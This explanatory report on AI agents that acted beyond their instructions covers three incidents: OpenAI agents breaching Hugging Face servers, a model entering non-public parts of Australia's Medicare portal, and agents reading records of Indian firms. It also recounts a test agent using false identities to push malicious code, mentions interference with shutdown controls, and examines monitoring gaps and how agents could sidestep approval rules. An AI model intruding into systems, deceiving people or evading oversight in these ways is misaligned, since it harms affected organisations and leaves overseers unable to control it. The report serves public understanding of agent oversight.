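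According to OpenAI, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The breach is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users should expect, but better evidence of the risk inside AI companies, where agents can be both more capable and less restricted than the public versions.

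The damage was limited. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI to explain the delay.

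### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its records for similar events, and it found one that had happened three weeks earlier. In June, OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. But it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The model was being trained and evaluated, and it did not have the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

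Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists the dates in Australian time, based on documents the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after the team recorded the incident.

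The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day. They found it the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The public heard about it on 24 September, more than three months after it happened.

Most of the delay before the email was time taken to detect the breach. Even if OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August, the agency would not have known about it for almost eight weeks. The month after that is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health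 portal* (2026).

The first report was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, the company listed credentials in a public statement among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI has consistently said it found no sign of access to patients' records.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the access was unauthorised and that the company should have responded better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

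### Organisations that noticed nothing

On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI companies had told it about similar incidents. During research and evaluation, the companies' agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. According to Aryan (2026) in *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation*, none of the organisations had detected the access. The AI companies found it in their own internal reviews.

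The agents mostly got in through exposed credentials and overly permissive access settings. This may help explain why nobody noticed, since someone using a valid password looks much like an authorised user in an organisation's records. India requires organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, so the deadline doesn't apply to incidents that go unnoticed.

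CERT-In didn't name the organisations, AI companies or models, or say how many organisations and records were involved, as Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes. The delay therefore can't be compared with the Australian one.

| | Agent's action | AI company noticed | Affected organisation learned of it | Through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | By 13 July | Its own detection |
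| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | OpenAI's email |
| Indian organisations | Not published | Not published | Not published | AI companies' disclosures |

The Indian cases don't show that organisations generally fail to notice intruding agents. CERT-In was describing incidents that AI companies had reported. If an organisation had caught an agent itself, it might have reported an ordinary cyberattack without knowing that an AI company was responsible. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026), and an agent that reads only a few files is much harder to spot.

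For organisations like those in India, monitoring by the AI company may be the only check that works. This is uncomfortable because the company whose agent caused the problem decides how thoroughly to investigate and when to tell anyone.

### What incident counts can show

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The low total is not necessarily reassuring, because OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The database's maintainers decide whether to count such cases as 53 incidents or one.

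Other collections have very different totals. The security company Manifold lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The Orca AI Incident Archive, also from a technology company, has 354 records, but these include 85 research items and 70 policy developments, and only 127 involve confirmed harm, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). Just 25 are tagged as agents running out of control.

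Broader databases are even less useful for this purpose. The AI Incident Database recorded 346 incidents in 2025, but Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reports that 179 of them involved faked voices, videos or images. According to Heute's *Wenn KI versagt*, ai-incidents.eu opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, and the same event may appear in several records.

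The largest and vaguest figure comes from Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, which repeats a claim by unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some of these are routine tests in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. If the number is even roughly right, the public databases contain a tiny and unrepresentative part of the incidents AI companies know about.

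None of these totals gives a rate, because none comes with the number of actions agents took. Atlassian's server alone handles over 1.6 million write actions per working day, so dividing 30 incidents by all agent activity since 2022 would give a tiny fraction. That fraction would be meaningless because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

The same problem affects trends. The Orca archive has 121 records for 2025 and 232 for roughly the first nine months of 2026, or about 2.6 times as many per month. If the number of agent actions grew tenfold over the same period (an invented figure), records per action fell by about three quarters.

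More reporting can also look like more harm, and reporting almost certainly increased in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI searched "billions" of training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare incident, which had happened in June. Without the breach, the public might never have heard about it. OpenAI also identified activity on three other Australian government websites. At one of them, the downloaded material appears to have been public already, and attempts to get around access controls failed. Someone compiling a database could reasonably count the Australian activity as one incident or four.

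In July tests, UK AI Security Institute researchers found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* stresses that the 8% isn't a failure rate for commercial products, because the researchers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. Repeating the test on newer models under the same conditions would show whether this behaviour is becoming more common. Incident databases can't show this because they don't count the runs without incidents.

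Incident reports are more useful for learning how guardrails fail, but most lack the necessary detail. Only 24% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with a full explanation of the cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, which includes both the time a company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to disclose it. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, and a company can shorten the second by choosing to disclose sooner.

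### Hype or warning

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that every such incident is evidence of "rogue AI". He accepts that agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways their operators didn't intend, but he sees no sign of the science-fiction scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. He also told Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do, because hype attracts investment and could lead to regulation that puts the largest companies at the centre.

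Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School, finds it increasingly hard to believe that the Hugging Face incident was a marketing stunt, as some people initially suspected. He noted that similar behaviour then appeared in other tests, including those of the UK AI Security Institute, and said it went from interesting to "it's happening everywhere".

Schneier seems right about the publicity. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI admitted any part in it, and the Medicare case ended with an OpenAI executive apologising to lawmakers in a country where the company wants to build data centres. A company looking for attention would be unlikely to send the news to an inbox for public tips. Thickstun's point applies more strongly to how companies describe these events. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for the world, which draws attention to the power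 of its models and to its decision to run them without its usual monitors.

"Everywhere" is accurate if it means that the behaviour isn't confined to one company, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests. There is hardly any evidence about how often this happens, so it would be wrong to read the word as a claim about frequency. The two experts disagree less than their tone suggests. Both describe agents that pursue the goal they were given in a way nobody wanted, which can cause serious damage even if the agents aren't superhuman.

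### Pauses after the incidents

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff ran smaller tests. OpenAI says this work caused significant costs and delays, which makes its response more persuasive than a promise to do better.

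On 7 August, OpenAI separately paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. It did so because tests had shown advances in coding and hacking, and it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the level it calls "critical". The training pause, by contrast, followed something that agents had already done.

A pause limits the number of risky actions while a company repairs its checks, but it doesn't repair the checks, so its value depends on what has changed when work resumes. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. That closes the particular gap that left the Hugging Face agents unmonitored.

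After the most severe alerts, OpenAI also requires its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents spent about two days in live systems, but too slow for an agent like the one at PocketOS, which finished in nine seconds.

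## Published safeguards and legal duties

OpenAI wrote new rules for itself after the Hugging Face breach and voluntarily published them. Most developers publish much less about how they control their agents, and the law does not yet make up for this. The EU's binding duty of human oversight for high-risk AI will not apply until December 2027, and it will exclude many agents that move money or edit files.

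### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition of the Index, covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to change things outside itself and make at least three tool calls without help, so all 30 can act as well as advise.

The researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demos, but didn't test how the agents behaved. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

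| Safeguard | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | Not disclosed for 25 |
| Testing by outsiders | Documented for 3, no information for 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | Published for 4 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | Documented for 9 |
| Any guardrail against harmful actions | None documented for 9 |

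The number of agents with their own safety report is four in the paper's main findings and in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, but two in one of the paper's case studies. A safety report on the model alone isn't enough, because the same model is more dangerous when it has a tool for issuing refunds.

The researchers assigned the Index's autonomy levels themselves, so the Index can't show how many developers disclose their agents' autonomy. The five-level scale runs from the user as operator to the user as observer. Chat assistants mostly fell in the lower three levels and browser agents in the top two. Agents built on business platforms often ran at the upper three levels once deployed, even though a person had configured them step by step. These ratings describe what a product allows, but a careful user may supervise it more closely.

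Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no public information and used "None" only for confirmed absences. For example, an outside firm tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, by trying to break into it, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Breeze is also one of four agents that run autonomously without a documented way to stop them, though it asks users by default to approve actions.

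For some safeguards, the documentation matters almost as much as the safeguard. A stop button, for example, is little use to a shop clerk who can't find it while an agent is emailing 2,000 customers. Other safeguards, such as a sandbox that confines the agent, work whether or not anyone has read about them.

Developers left 135 of the 240 safety fields empty (56%), compared with 17% of all fields. Business platforms left the largest share empty, at 66%. This may be partly because these platforms leave many guardrails to their customers. If the lamp shop built its refund agent on one, the shop would choose the permissions and approval steps, and the platform would have no single set of safeguards to describe. But the shop couldn't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

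Thorough documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard works, either. OpenAI makes two of the three agents with documented outside testing, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that its monitors didn't cover. The Index leaves out internal systems, so it couldn't have shown that gap.

Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, said that recent agents work longer without people but that "we don't see more information on the safety of these systems", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). He may well be right, but we can't confirm the trend by comparing the two editions of the Index, because the 2025 edition covers fewer agents and uses different criteria. Some entries are also out of date. Claude Code, for example, changed its default from manual approval to automated review eight months after the cutoff.

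### What the rules require

Four sets of rules or guidance come up most often in discussions of agent oversight. This is how they stood in December 2026:

| | Binding? | Whom it covers | Individual actions or models? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Whole systems, which people must be able to override and stop | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
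| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Individual actions, with approval for high-stakes or irreversible ones | Current version published 20 May 2026 |
| NIST's classification of agent tools | No | Anyone who chooses to use it | Types of tool, with no required checks | Published August 2025 |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | Companies' controls and audits | Signed 29 September 2026 |

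Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone competent.

The duty depends on what a system is for, not on the size of a particular action. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing. An agent that screened the lamp shop's job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but the agent that pays the shop's suppliers normally wouldn't, even if it moved $80,000 at a time.

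These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they will now apply to high-risk uses on the Act's list from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI covered by EU product legislation, such as the rules on toys, from 2 August 2028.

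The lawmakers say they delayed the rules because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. Their claim that the changes don't reduce protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay, since a person affected by a high-risk system in early 2027 will lack protections that the original timetable would have provided.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. The definition now excludes systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience. This exclusion will probably cover many agents built into products.

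The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since August 2025, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Europe therefore regulates the models behind many agents before it regulates human oversight of the high-risk systems built on them. If the lamp shop were in the EU, its owner would already have to support her staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, she would have had to ensure that their understanding was sufficient.

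Singapore's guidance deals with agents much more directly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment, then requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes or irreversible actions such as payments above a set amount.

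IMDA also recommends auditing whether the human checks still work. The May version added advice to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are more revealing, since a clerk who approves a $5,000 refund in one second can't have checked the order, whereas a low rate of overruling may simply mean that the agent is right.

Under the first version of Singapore's framework, human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task, according to the summary in CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. But on Anthropic's API, people were involved less often in complex tasks than in simple ones. This suggests that many companies would have to change how they work to follow the guidance. It doesn't show that anyone ignored it, because Anthropic's data cover customers in many countries and end at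 about the time the framework first appeared.

So far, NIST has mostly contributed a shared vocabulary. Stein used its categories of perception, reasoning and action to count tools. A regulator could use the same categories to decide which tools need approval, but they are too broad to use alone, since logging in to an account and wiring money out of it both count as actions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It might be most useful inside the companies, where an auditor could check, for example, that monitors are running during tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

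### The rules and the spread of action tools

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, almost four months before MCP's release. Action tools then rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool downloads by February 2026. Singapore published the first version of its framework near the end of that period, and the White House accord followed seven months later. The first postponed EU duties will apply 21 months after the end of Stein's data.

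Binding rules on oversight have lagged behind the tools, but the dates don't show how well protected people were in the meantime. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code though none of these rules required it, and a law in force protects nobody if companies ignore it or if the reviewer it requires approves everything.

The Act's scope may matter more than its delay. Software and IT servers account for 90% of MCP server downloads, and ordinary programming isn't on the high-risk list. Article 14 therefore probably wouldn't have covered most of the agents behind the rise in action tools, even if it had applied on time.

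### Should a person have to approve every consequential action?

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study that it is too early for governments to mandate particular forms of oversight. It warned that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It preferred rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

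Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions, such as large financial transfers and legal registrations. This is far narrower than requiring approval for every action, so the two positions are compatible for most of what agents do. They conflict over whether the law should require a person's approval even for a short list of dangerous actions.

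The example of file edits supports Anthropic's position. Suppose the lamp shop's agent makes 2,000 edits to the website's code in a week. At ten seconds each, approving them would take the owner about five and a half hours, and she would probably stop reading long before the end. Testing the finished site protects her better and takes less time, because she can restore any file from an earlier version.

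The case of a bank transfer supports Stein's view. Suppose the agent sends $80,000 to the wrong wholesaler and the payment settles within seconds. The owner can't intervene in time, even if she is watching closely. To meet Anthropic's own standard, the payment would have to be held until she approves it, or for a fixed period in which she can cancel it.

The choice between approval and a cancellation period matters most when she doesn't respond. If she is asleep, the transfer goes through after a one-hour cancellation period, but not if it needs her authentication. A late payment to a wholesaler usually costs much less than $80,000, so requiring authentication seems right here.

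Authentication is also harder for an agent to bypass than an ordinary prompt. An agent that controls the owner's browser could click "approve", but it can't enter a code from a phone it has no access to. Entering the code shows that a person took part, but she may not have read the details. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so authentication requests should be rare and should state the amount and recipient plainly.

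A legal requirement would have to deal with several ways around it:

- An agent could stay below a threshold by splitting a large payment, so the rule would need a limit on the total as well.
- A file edit can be as consequential as a transfer if it changes the account that payments go to.
- An agent can make a transfer through a browser, where the software running it may see only a click. The bank is better placed to enforce the rule, because it sees a transfer whichever tool the agent used.

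Companies that sell AI agents have a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, because an agent that keeps stopping gets less done and is less attractive to buyers. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, and Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by pointing out that developers who use it ship more code.

That interest is a better reason to doubt Anthropic about payments than about file edits, where the case against constant approval is strong on its own. Anthropic's evidence on how people supervise agents comes mostly from software, and the company acknowledges that the shift away from approval may be slower or take a different form where results are harder to check. Its data therefore can't show that monitoring would protect a bank's customers as well as approval does.

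Existing rules reflect both views. Article 14 is close to Anthropic's position, since it mainly requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a system. Its main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Singapore's framework is closer to Stein's position. IMDA regards continuous oversight of every workflow as impractical at scale but recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. In the lamp shop, the agent would edit the website freely and the owner would authenticate large payments.

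### Government monitoring of tools

For rules like these to work, regulators also need to know what agents are starting to do. Stein proposes that governments monitor public registries of agent tools, which can reveal new uses before they become common. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chat service in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August, so a government monitoring GitHub would have had four to eight months' notice.

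Payment tools can be spotted early in the same way. Stein sees tool counts as a starting point that helps officials decide which companies to interview and what usage data to request. In finance, the next step would be to measure agents' share of transactions and look for signs that many agents are acting at the same time.

The method works best for narrow tools, because the description of a general-purpose tool, such as a browser, doesn't show what an agent will do with it. General-purpose tools made up half of downloads by February 2026. Stein expects tool counts to show less about which industries are using agents as these tools spread. Public registries also omit companies' private tools, and the method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as needed.

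Stein suggests monitoring "skills", which are published instructions for using tools in a particular workflow. A skill for paying invoices through a browser would reveal a purpose that the browser tool doesn't. But a company has no more reason to publish its skills than to publish its private tools.

The other option is to count what agents do when they reach a bank, shop or government website. This requires recognising them, which most agents make difficult. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents publish the stable identifiers and network addresses that a website needs to verify them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Unless other developers do something similar, a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer or her agent made a transfer,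 and a regulator can't get a reliable count from the bank.
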